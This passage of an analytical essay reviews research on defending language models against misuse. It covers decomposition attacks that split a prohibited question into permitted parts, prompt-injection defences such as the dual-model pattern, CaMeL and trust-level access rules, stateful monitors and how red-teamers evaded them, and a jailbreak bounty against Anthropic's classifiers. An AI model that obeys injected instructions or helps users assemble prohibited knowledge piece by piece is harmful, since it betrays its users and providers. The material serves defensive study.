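so the attack either succeeds or fails. Jailbreaks and prompt injections belong here. An inferential adversary wants to know something, and succeeds to the extent that the replies bring him closer to it, whether or not any single reply is prohibited. (The names are a little confusing, because inference control is also part of computer security.)

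To score an inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues compare his confidence in the correct answer before and after the exchange. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

$$\text{IIL}=p_{\text{after}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Multiplying the logarithm by the final confidence distinguishes a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 from a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both rises are ninefold, so their logarithms are equal, but the first attacker now probably has the answer, while the second still almost certainly doesn't. In nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, the first rise gives 0.9 × ln 9 ≈ 1.98 and the second gives 0.009 × ln 9 ≈ 0.02.

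This measure depends heavily on the starting point. An attacker who moves from 0.9 to certainty scores 0.11, while one who moves from 0.001 to 0.9 scores 6.1. A few questions on which the attacker was confidently wrong at the start can therefore raise an average a great deal.

### The test on filtered questions

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They kept only the questions that the filter Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its inputs and outputs. A smaller model generated the attacks, each limited to about six exchanges. It used either an automated form of mosaic prompting, which Glukhov and colleagues call a decomposition attack, or an adapted version of PAIR, an established automated jailbreaking method.

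| Attacker's model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

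The leakage figures are means with standard errors. A flag is an exchange that a filter marked as unsafe. If the logarithms are natural, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to confidence rising from 25% to about 81%, and a leakage of 0.43 corresponds to confidence rising from 25% to about 55%.

Decomposition leaked more and triggered fewer flags in all four comparisons. With Llama as the attacker, the difference in leakage was significant in both biology (p = 0.0055) and chemistry (p = 0.0004). With Mistral, it was significant at the usual 5% level in biology (p = 0.034) but not in chemistry (p = 0.317). The largest gap, 0.95 against 0.43, is less certain than it looks because it would not pass a standard correction for running four tests, which requires p below 0.0125.

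PAIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to get a clear answer to a question that the filter already classified as unsafe. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this as one reason for its lower scores. The result shows that attackers have an alternative when a filter blocks the direct question, but it doesn't show whether mosaics generally work better than jailbreaks.

For the conference version, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, with 744 questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, four target models and three attacking models. Decomposition again did better than PAIR on average. It kept its advantage against a model that had gone through "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had cut that model's own WMDP score from 66% to 37.5% (guessing gives 25%). The result is slightly puzzling, because a model with less hazardous knowledge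 should have less to leak. Some of the gain may come from the attacking model working through a question in steps, which can improve an answer even if the target contributes little, and the leakage measure cannot separate this effect from the target's contribution.

The method often failed too. Some of the attacker's questions lacked the context the target needed to answer them, and a question about a single fact may not break down into useful parts.

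### How much the attacker gains

These tests partly answer the objection that the attacker must already know the structure S, since a small model found useful questions without a person's help. But the tests were multiple-choice, so the model already had the candidate answers. Choosing from a list is much easier than working out an answer from nothing, and someone with a real harmful project has no such list.

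The gain over other sources is also uncertain. Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker after the exchange with the same attacker before it, not with one who uses a search engine. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches and unguarded open models are enough to solve most existing safety tests. It also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. WMDP is therefore a poor stand-in for knowledge that providers prohibit, and the conference version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* acknowledges that domain experts did not consider WMDP's questions explicitly dangerous.

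Brown and colleagues define the gain from a guarded model on a set of tasks T as

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where r_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. To measure it, they looked for questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models can answer when willing. Of 4,800 generated candidates, 50 biology questions survived.

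GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered only 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaking methods raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to between 45% and 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% correctly without any attack, and the best jailbreak worked better than decomposition, reaching 89% compared with 82%. Decomposition thus seems to matter most for the models with the strongest refusals, which would make sense if refusals block direct requests but nothing prevents users from combining permitted answers.

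The test has weaknesses of its own. It has only fifty questions, and the correct answer to each is whatever several strong models agreed on. Brown and colleagues used the same weak model to select the questions and as the baseline, so it scores badly alone partly because they had discarded the questions it could answer. The questions are still multiple-choice, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model. The results are evidence that permitted answers can help a weak model with questions a stronger one refuses, but much weaker evidence that they would help a person carry out a dangerous project.

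### A limit on leakage, and what it costs

A filter that checks single outputs cannot guarantee much against an inferential adversary. Glukhov and colleagues therefore propose a different guarantee, information censorship, which limits how much an attacker can expect to learn over k exchanges. Let h be a record of k questions and replies, p_M(h) the probability that the defended system M produces it, and A_q the set of prohibited answers to the attacker's real question q. The expected leakage is

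$$I_{A_q}=\sum_h p_M(h)\sum_{a\in A_q}p(a\mid h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid h,q)}{p(a\mid q)}.$$

A defence satisfies information censorship if this never exceeds a chosen limit ε, whichever k questions the attacker asks and whichever beliefs he starts with, out of a set Φ of possible starting beliefs:

$$\sup_{p\in\Phi;\;q_1,\dots,q_k} I_{A_q}\le\epsilon .$$

Only confidence in prohibited answers counts. If a reader becomes certain that the butler did it, the bookshop has leaked nothing.

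Their example of such a defence for a single exchange is randomised response, which they adapted from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The system returns the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as a blank, where

$$t=\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\text{largest expected leakage from one reply}},\,1\right).$$

If the worst case is 2 nats and the limit is 0.1, then t is 0.05 and the user gets a blank 95% of the time. Blanks are useless to honest users, so the system keeps only 5% of its value on the inputs it treats this way. To set t, the provider would also have to know the worst case over every possible question and attacker. Nobody has a practical way to compute that.

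The limit applies to an average, and one attempt in twenty still returns the whole reply. An attacker who repeats the question 20 times has a 64% chance of receiving it at least once. This would do little to reassure a provider who fears a single serious leak.

A reader can ask repeatedly and combine the replies, so it matters how leakage adds up. Glukhov and colleagues state a theorem that k exchanges leak at most kε, plus a term for dependence between the replies, which they say disappears if every reply follows deterministically from a single true answer. The theorem appears to be false as stated. Suppose the gardener, the cook and the nephew are equally likely suspects, and the bookshop's assistant truthfully answers "Is it the cook?" and "Is it the nephew?" but returns a blank to everything else. One "no" raises the reader's confidence in the gardener from 1/3 to 1/2, a leakage of ½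 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.20. The theorem therefore limits the leakage from two replies to about 0.41, but two "no"s make the reader certain it was the gardener, a leakage of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The limit also fails on average across all three possible murderers (0.37 against a limit of 0.27). The error seems to come from the last step of the proof, which sums over all answers although the measure counts only prohibited ones. Ordinary mutual information, which counts all answers, obeys a limit of this kind. A provider could use it instead, but would then have to treat growing confidence in a harmless answer as a leak. The example also matters outside the proof, because a mosaic is a threat when its parts reveal more together than separately.

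The trade-off theorem concerns a single exchange and does not depend on that result. It sets a ceiling on what an honest user can learn from a reply Y:

$$I(\text{user};Y)\le\epsilon+\inf_{q,\,p}\Big[H(\text{user}\mid\text{attacker})+I_{A_q^c}(\text{attacker};Y)\Big].$$

H(user | attacker) is the uncertainty that remains about the answer to the honest user's question once the answer to the attacker's question is known. The last term is how much an attacker learns about permitted answers from the reply. The infimum means that the malicious question with the lowest total sets the ceiling. This will often be the question closest to what the honest user wants to know.

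An editor who needs the murderer's name for a study guide wants exactly what the shop prohibits, so H is zero for her. She can learn little more than ε unless the reply makes some permitted answer more likely. A customer who asks about opening hours loses nothing, because the murderer's name contains no information about them. Glukhov and colleagues say that defences of this kind "inevitably" reduce usefulness, but how much depends on how far honest and malicious interests overlap. In biology or security research they may overlap a great deal. The theorem also assumes that the defence treats the editor and the attacker alike, which a provider could avoid by checking who is asking.

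### Detecting misuse across queries and accounts

A provider can also try to notice a mosaic while someone is assembling it. For this it needs a stateful defence, meaning one that keeps evidence from earlier conversations. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector that uses the equation w = S(e₁, …, eₙ) from the defender's side. Experts list the components of known attacks in advance. The detector represents each session j as a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ, that records which components the user obtained, and it combines the rows so that a component counts if any session supplied it:

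$$V=v_1\vee v_2\vee\dots\vee v_m .$$

The detector then reports that a user has k of the n components of a given attack. A person can check this report more easily than a classifier's score. But the detector can recognise only structures the experts thought of. An honest reader who loves the novel might also ask about the same things an attacker would, such as keys, alibis and injuries.

A detector can miss attacks even when it has the whole history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compares detectors on 26 attacks spread over several sessions. A judge that read each session separately caught 14, and one that read the full log caught 13. The full log revealed some attacks that were invisible in single sessions, but its unrelated material made other evidence harder to find, and the second judge missed six attacks the first had caught. The best detector caught 19, and every detector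 that relied only on a language model missed the same five attacks.

Attackers can open new accounts, so some detectors look for related activity across users. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When enough evidence builds up in a group, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests. It relies on trained models for its judgements, and its shared records and escalation of rare alarms are familiar from security monitoring.

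They tested it on cybersecurity exercises hidden in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 75% with 2.7% false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and false alarms held at 1.47%, their monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so some attackers who were counted as caught may already have obtained much of what they wanted.

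Even the lower false-alarm rate is a problem at scale, because it would wrongly flag 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks probably make up far less than one in a hundred real conversations, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew.

Brown and colleagues then had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. The attackers found ways to scatter related requests over different groups, so the team changed the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop one tend to try many variants, even when they switch accounts. Brown and colleagues still say that stateful monitoring "does not solve" distributed misuse, because a determined attacker can disguise the parts well enough to make partial progress.

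These results weaken the 2024 claim that nobody can track a mosaic spread over several accounts, at least when all the accounts are with one provider and the requests are similar. If a user gets one part from a rival company's model and another from an open model on her own computer, no single provider has enough of the record to connect the requests.

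## 2023 to 2025: access control applied to language models

Both versions of the censorship paper end with appendices on what to build instead of a filter. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no program can reliably judge what a text means, so they look for rules that a simple program can check. They describe prompt templates, which restrict a model's output to sentences that people have approved in advance, and an access-control framework, which limits which parts of a system may read from, write to or command which others. They report no test of either idea. Others have built and measured similar systems, but mostly to stop prompt injection, and their designs help much less against jailbreaks.

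### Approved sentences with blanks

A prompt template is a sentence with blanks in it. Formally, it is a sequence

$$T=(t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n),\qquad t_i\in\Sigma\cup V,$$

where each tᵢ is either an ordinary token from the alphabet Σ or a variable from a separate set V. One of the paper's templates for an email assistant is "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]." The variables are pointers. The text that belongs in the blanks stays in separate storage until ordinary software inserts it.

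The language model only has to classify requests. If the bookshop's manager types "can you get Bob and me in a room on Friday?", the model picks the scheduling template. A user may confuse or deliberately mislead the model, but it can still only pick another template from the list. The guarantee therefore depends on the list being short enough for people to check every entry, not on how well the model understands requests. To write the list, Glukhov and colleagues suggest grouping a large number of past requests and drafting a template for each common kind.

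The blanks need checking too. If the scheduling template allows 20 attendees, 30 dates and 16 times, it can produce 9,600 sentences, and a program can easily verify each entry. An email subject blank that accepts any 50 letters and spaces has more than 10⁷¹ possible fillings, and some of them are instructions to whatever model reads the sentence next. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues thought verifying how each template affects the models and tools that receive it was enough. In the 2024 version, they add that the blanks must be limited to permitted options, a check that ordinary software handles separately.

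Templates make a model much less useful, because the list excludes every harmless sentence that nobody thought to include. Suppose users' requests must match templates as well, and the model always gives the same answer to the same request. The developer could then run the model once on each permitted request, store the answers and switch the model off. Users could no longer trick the model, but Glukhov and colleagues concede that this lookup table would be far less useful than a language model. A bookshop could use one to give its opening hours, but not to discuss a customer's taste in novels.

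An approved template can also be the wrong one to use. "Forward the email from [Sender] to [Recipient]" is harmless if the manager asked for it, but it leaks the email if a stranger's message caused the model to select it. The designer of a system that acts therefore needs rules about who may trigger each action, in addition to a list of permitted sentences.

### Levels of secrecy and levels of trust

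The access framework divides a system into subjects that give instructions, tools that carry them out, and objects that store data. Users are subjects, an email-sending service is a tool, and a calendar file is an object. A language model is both a subject and a tool because it issues instructions and follows them. It cannot reliably tell its user's instructions apart from sentences in a file that look like instructions. Glukhov and colleagues trace much of prompt injection to the model's double role as subject and tool.

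The designer then gives each subject s a level λ(s) and each object o a level λ(o) on an ordered scale. Two models from the 1970s use these levels, Bell and LaPadula's to protect confidentiality and Biba's to protect integrity. A higher level means more secret in Bell and LaPadula's model and more trustworthy in Biba's.

| Model | s may read o if | s may write to o if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (confidentiality) | λ(o) ≤ λ(s) | λ(o) ≥ λ(s) |
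| Biba (integrity) | λ(o) ≥ λ(s) | λ(o) ≤ λ(s) |

Bell-LaPadula allows an officer with secret clearance to read a public notice but not to copy secrets into it. Biba prohibits a trusted accounting program from taking figures from an anonymous web form, and the form from overwriting the accounts.

Glukhov and colleagues choose the Biba rules, because in a prompt injection untrusted text corrupts a trusted process. They add that a tool may execute instructions only from subjects at its own level or higher, and that a subject may not create a tool or object above its own level. Information can then flow only downward, from more trusted parts to less trusted ones. (They say the framework adapts easily to confidentiality, but the read rule they give as an example is the integrity rule again. Bell and LaPadula's runs the other way.)

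### The rules at work in an email assistant

Suppose the bookshop uses two levels of trust. The manager, her calendar, the customer list and the email tool are at the high level, and anything a stranger sends is at the low level. In this framework many models start at the lowest level and take on the level of whichever subject first prompts them, so the assistant the manager talks to becomes a high-level model.

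A stranger emails a manager to ask for a meeting, and the email contains a hidden instruction for any assistant to send him the customer list. The manager asks her assistant what the email is about. The read rule blocks the assistant from reading the email because the email is less trusted than the assistant, so the hidden instruction never reaches a model that could act on it.

A second model, whose first prompt is the stranger's message, stays at the low level and may read the email. If it fully obeys the hidden line, it tells the sending tool to email the customer list, but the tool rule blocks the request because the model is below the tool's level. If it then tries to put a false appointment in the manager's calendar, the write rule blocks that.

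The second model may write a summary, but only into a low-level file, which the manager's assistant may not read. Strictly applied, the rules don't let the manager read it either. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is too restrictive to be practical on its own, so they bring back templates. The second model picks the template "[Sender's Name] requests a meeting on [Meeting Date] at [Meeting Time]", and ordinary software checks that the date field contains a date and that the sender is a known contact before the completed sentence passes to the high level. The stranger can still lie about the date, as he could in any email, but he cannot get an instruction to the high level.

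The integrity rules leave the customer list exposed in another way. They let the low-level model read the list, because reading more trustworthy data does not corrupt the model, and they let the manager's assistant paste it into a message to an outsider. Bell-LaPadula blocks both flows if the list is labeled secret and the low-level model and the message are not. But on its own, it would let the manager's assistant read the stranger's email, including the hidden line. A designer therefore needs both integrity and secrecy labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each piece of data a pair of labels, such as "trusted, secret" for the customer list. A draft reply that combines the list with the stranger's text becomes "untrusted, secret", the most restricted of the four possible pairs.

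### Two models and a controller

Three months before the first version of the censorship paper, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a simpler form of the same separation. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a privileged model that takes the user's instructions and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and cannot use tools. A controller, written as ordinary software, passes material between them.

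If the manager asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and have VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model, stores the result as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends an instruction to display VAR2. It never receives any of the stranger's text. Willison lets the privileged model receive the quarantined model's output only when software can verify it, as with one category from a fixed list. Such an output is very close to a template, and Glukhov and colleagues remark that their templates would fit easily into his design.

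Willison did not measure how well his solution worked. He called it "pretty bad" because it complicates development, makes the assistant worse to use, and fails if a developer mistakenly passes untrusted text to the privileged model. He also pointed out that an attacker could use a summary to trick the manager herself into pasting private data into a stranger's website.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich identified a further flaw in the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). An attacker can change a value that the plan uses without changing the plan itself. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model makes a sound plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hidden line in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then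 sends the reminder to the attacker.

### CaMeL

The team's own system, CaMeL, tracks where such values come from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything has read the email. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to every value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets these labels out as pairs (S, R), where S is the set of sources that influenced the value and R is the set of parties who may read it. A value computed from a and b carries the restrictions of both:

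$$(S,R)=(S_a\cup S_b,\;R_a\cap R_b).$$

In the example, the address comes from the email, so its label lists the email as a source. A policy lets the program send mail only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the interpreter stops and prompts the manager. The label on R protects secrets in the same way. If Bob may read the meeting notes but only the manager may read the customer list, then only the manager may read a text that draws on both. The interpreter won't send that text to Bob.

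Debenedetti and colleagues claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". Willison says he had seen no earlier mitigation that could claim this. The guarantee is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. If the system asks for approval too often, people start to click "yes" without reading. An injection can also still change the wording of an email that the program was already going to send to Bob.

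Rival developers have measured how much CaMeL's protections reduce its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an assistant uses for everyday tasks. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the developers' own system. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a competing system completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's tasks in the workplace chat program Slack as CaMeL did with policies switched on, and about 15% more with them off. The policies therefore seem to account for much of the gap. Neither system let any of the 105 attacks succeed even without policies, so isolation alone was enough to stop these attacks.

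These teams were all promoting alternatives to CaMeL, and its score depends a great deal on the set-up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one, and Debenedetti and colleagues had to add format descriptions for their own tests. The score a rival team reports for CaMeL therefore depends partly on how well that team documented the tools.

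Some loss of usefulness is hard to avoid in any system that tracks labels this way, because restrictions accumulate as values combine, a problem security researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of agents and tools and found that the network's structure was strongly associated with the loss (a rank correlation of up to 0.96). Better layouts reduced the loss but could not prevent it, so the researchers conclude that designers also need ways to remove labels safely. The template that let a meeting request into the manager's level was one such way.

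Newer designs reduce task completion less in ordinary use. In *Kairos*, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 37.8% of the time on a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Defences that only change the wording of the prompt lowered this rate by at most 10.2 percentage points, while the *Kairos* system, which enforces its rules at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the computer, lowered it to 1.7%. With this system, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 53.3% without the defence. Under attack, it completed 37.1% with the defence and 55.5% without it.

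### Six patterns for narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and 12 colleagues, including Debenedetti, wrote a more practical guide, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can give reliable guarantees, and suggest building assistants that can do less. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Their six patterns apply this principle with varying strictness.

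| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Little through the data, which the model never reads | Any request the developers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Change the content of a planned action | Plans that depend on earlier results |
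| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get one document misjudged | Tasks that don't split up this way |
| Dual model | A quarantined model reads the data and returns references | Corrupt a value or a draft | Tasks in which the data should shape the plan |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content of a planned email | Much the same as with a fixed plan |
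| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before a model writes the reply | Influence the query that the message produced | Replies that respond to the user's own wording |

The first pattern is essentially a list of prompt templates for actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and describe the loss of usefulness without measuring it. They expect little loss from giving an email and calendar assistant a fixed plan, since a stranger's message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. The loss is larger for a programming assistant, which in their safest version never reads outside documentation and receives only a strictly formatted list of functions, with no examples or explanations.

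### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on websites that use a database. A bookshop's website might build its database command by pasting in whatever a customer types in the search box. A customer who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, can make the database delete or reveal records. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

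In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It warns against the analogy because people with experience of web security tend to assume that prompt injection must have a similar remedy. A database handles commands and data by different mechanisms, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Training a model to give priority to its instructions, or marking the data with special tags, makes an attack harder but creates no such boundary. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

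He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only limit the damage a language model does. He therefore advises them to constrain its actions with ordinary software, log its tool calls to catch attackers who are still practising, and do without a language model if they cannot accept the remaining risk. He also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. This is nearly the Biba rule, except that the model moves down to the level of what it reads.

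The warning and the designs are compatible. CaMeL puts the boundary between instructions and data around the model rather than inside it, by setting the program before the data arrive. David C cites CaMeL and the six patterns as examples of the approach he wants.

### When the user is the attacker

Most of these designs depend on a trustworthy user, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Willison's dual-model pattern assumes that content from the user is fully trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly assume that a user gains nothing by attacking their email assistant, because it has the same access as the user.

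In a jailbreak, the user gains the answer. Suppose a reader gets the bookshop's assistant to reveal the murderer in a novel the model learned about in training. The instruction comes from the authorised user, and the reply goes back to the same user. A dual-model system or CaMeL would process this exchange correctly by its own rules, because it contains no untrusted data to separate from the instructions. The remedy for SQL injection fails for a related reason. A search box can treat everything a customer types as data, but a chat assistant has to treat her text as instructions, because its service is to follow them.

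The designer could instead label the provider as trusted, the reader as untrusted and the novel's ending as secret, so that Bell-LaPadula forbids the reader to read the ending. This works if the ending is stored in a file. The bookshop can keep the last chapter away from any model that serves customers, and a model that has never had access to the chapter cannot quote it, though it may predict the murderer from the earlier ones. But if the model learned the ending in training, the knowledge is spread over its parameters along with everything else it learned, and these designs cannot label a single fact there. The label has to cover the whole model, and the rule then keeps the reader from everything it writes. To make the assistant useful again, the provider has to release the harmless replies, which means judging what each reply gives away with the kind of semantic filter the framework was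 meant to replace. The alternatives are to limit replies to a list of templates or to give different people different permissions, as in programmes for verified users.

The proofs in the censorship paper concern a provider who wants to withhold knowledge from a user, but the framework in its appendix mainly protects tools and files from corruption. Glukhov and colleagues come close to acknowledging this mismatch when they write that such methods may not guarantee permissible outputs but could prevent attacks on the tools and data that a model uses.

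Some of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' applications do face a hostile user, and their remedies for these follow the same division. One such application is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines but must not give medical advice. In their safest design, the model only finds relevant passages in the official leaflet, and the system displays them. The manufacturer has approved every sentence the user receives, so the design is effectively a template list. Even so, a determined user could persuade the model to leave out a passage about who should not take the drug.

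### Jailbreak harms that access control still reduces

An attacker may also jailbreak a model to make it take an action. A customer might get a shop's assistant to return somebody else's order, or get a booking assistant to list other customers' allergies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the assistant exactly the access that the user has. The order system then requires the customer's credentials and blocks access to other people's orders, whatever the model attempts, so a jailbreak doesn't let the customer do anything he couldn't do on the website. An assistant that runs code can do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs, which limits the damage a jailbreak can do to the provider's other systems.

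These controls work because they protect something outside the model and enforce rules that a program can check. They do little when the user has permission for the action. If the manager jailbreaks her own assistant into writing a fraudulent message and sends it from her own account, an access rule would allow it because she is authorised to send email. A cap on the number of recipients would limit the harm without anyone having to judge the message. A sandbox also can't stop a user from copying harmful code out of the chat and running it at home.

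### Kerckhoffs's principle

Glukhov and colleagues also endorse Kerckhoffs's principle, the assumption that the attacker knows the defence, which applies to filters as much as to access rules. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it in 1883 for military ciphers, in which only the key should have to stay secret. Designs leak, and an army can change a key much faster than it can replace a design. Engineers call reliance on a secret design "security through obscurity".

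The access framework meets this demand fairly easily. The bookshop could publish its levels, templates and policy on recipients. An attacker who knows that the assistant sends mail only to addresses in the manager's address book still has to get an address into the book. The remaining secrets are passwords and similar credentials, which the shop can replace in minutes.

A trained filter has no key, and its behaviour depends on its parameters. An attacker who obtains a copy can search on his own computer for text that the filter lets through, making unlimited attempts without anyone noticing the failures. Without a copy, he can try to train a substitute on similar data, as Biggio and colleagues' weaker attacker did against detectors of malicious files. Retraining changes the filter, but it takes far more work than changing a password, and the new version may share the old one's weaknesses.

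The principle doesn't require a provider to publish its filter. Secrecy can still delay attackers and force them to make attempts that the provider can detect. Glukhov and colleagues go further and recommend that providers be open about their methods, which they expect to produce more reliable defences. At minimum, the principle requires a realistic test, in which attackers know how the safeguard works and have time to adapt to it.

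## 2025 to 2026: how well trained safeguards hold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came close to such a test when it paid outsiders to attack a new kind of filter and described the system's architecture to them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The paper and a January 2026 successor make the best case for the machine-learning framing, because they show how robust careful training can make a filter that comes with no guarantee.

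Sharma and colleagues try to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most prohibited requests in a domain. This is an easier goal than the perfect filter of the 2023 proofs. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reason that a person without expertise would need detailed help with many separate steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on one request in ten would leave that person stuck, so safeguards can meet this goal even if they occasionally fail.

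### How written rules become a filter

The developers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry. The bookshop's constitution might block hints about the murderer and allow discussion of the setting, the author's other novels and gardening in general. A filter trained without an allowed list refuses too much.

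A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fall under each heading, along with harmful and harmless replies. To get more examples, the developers translate and reword these, apply known jailbreaks to them, and have a model invent further attacks. They also add a large pool of harmless text. If the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

They use this data to train two classifiers, both of them adapted language models. The input classifier reads the user's whole message. Its training includes attempts to agree on a code with the model, which is the danger behind the disguise proof. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. Its training minimises

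$$\lambda L_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big).$$

Here y is 1 if the full reply of T tokens is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p is the classifier's estimate of y after the first k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the developers add it with weight λ to limit overfitting. During training, they gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far in the reply. This matches how the system is used, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply.

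### Ten questions and a bounty

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many the model answered.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist of the information that an unguarded model typically gives. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. For most of the programme, attackers learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate that attackers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported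 hours.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no attacker got answers to more than six across all their reports.

Many of the best reports came from attackers who exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention items on the grading checklist. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the grading was weaker than the filter. These tactics also make the scores less reliable, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their checklists did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from information that would help someone build a weapon.

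One report looked like a complete success until the team traced it to a software error. The output classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the system could go on sending up to 128 tokens after a flag. Designers of reference monitors try to prevent this kind of enforcement failure.

To connect the results with real harm, Sharma and colleagues imagine a project with N steps in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all N answers is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative. It assumes the steps are independent, but an attacker who finds a method that works on one step will try it on the others, and can also retry failed steps.

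### Two systems behind the headline figures

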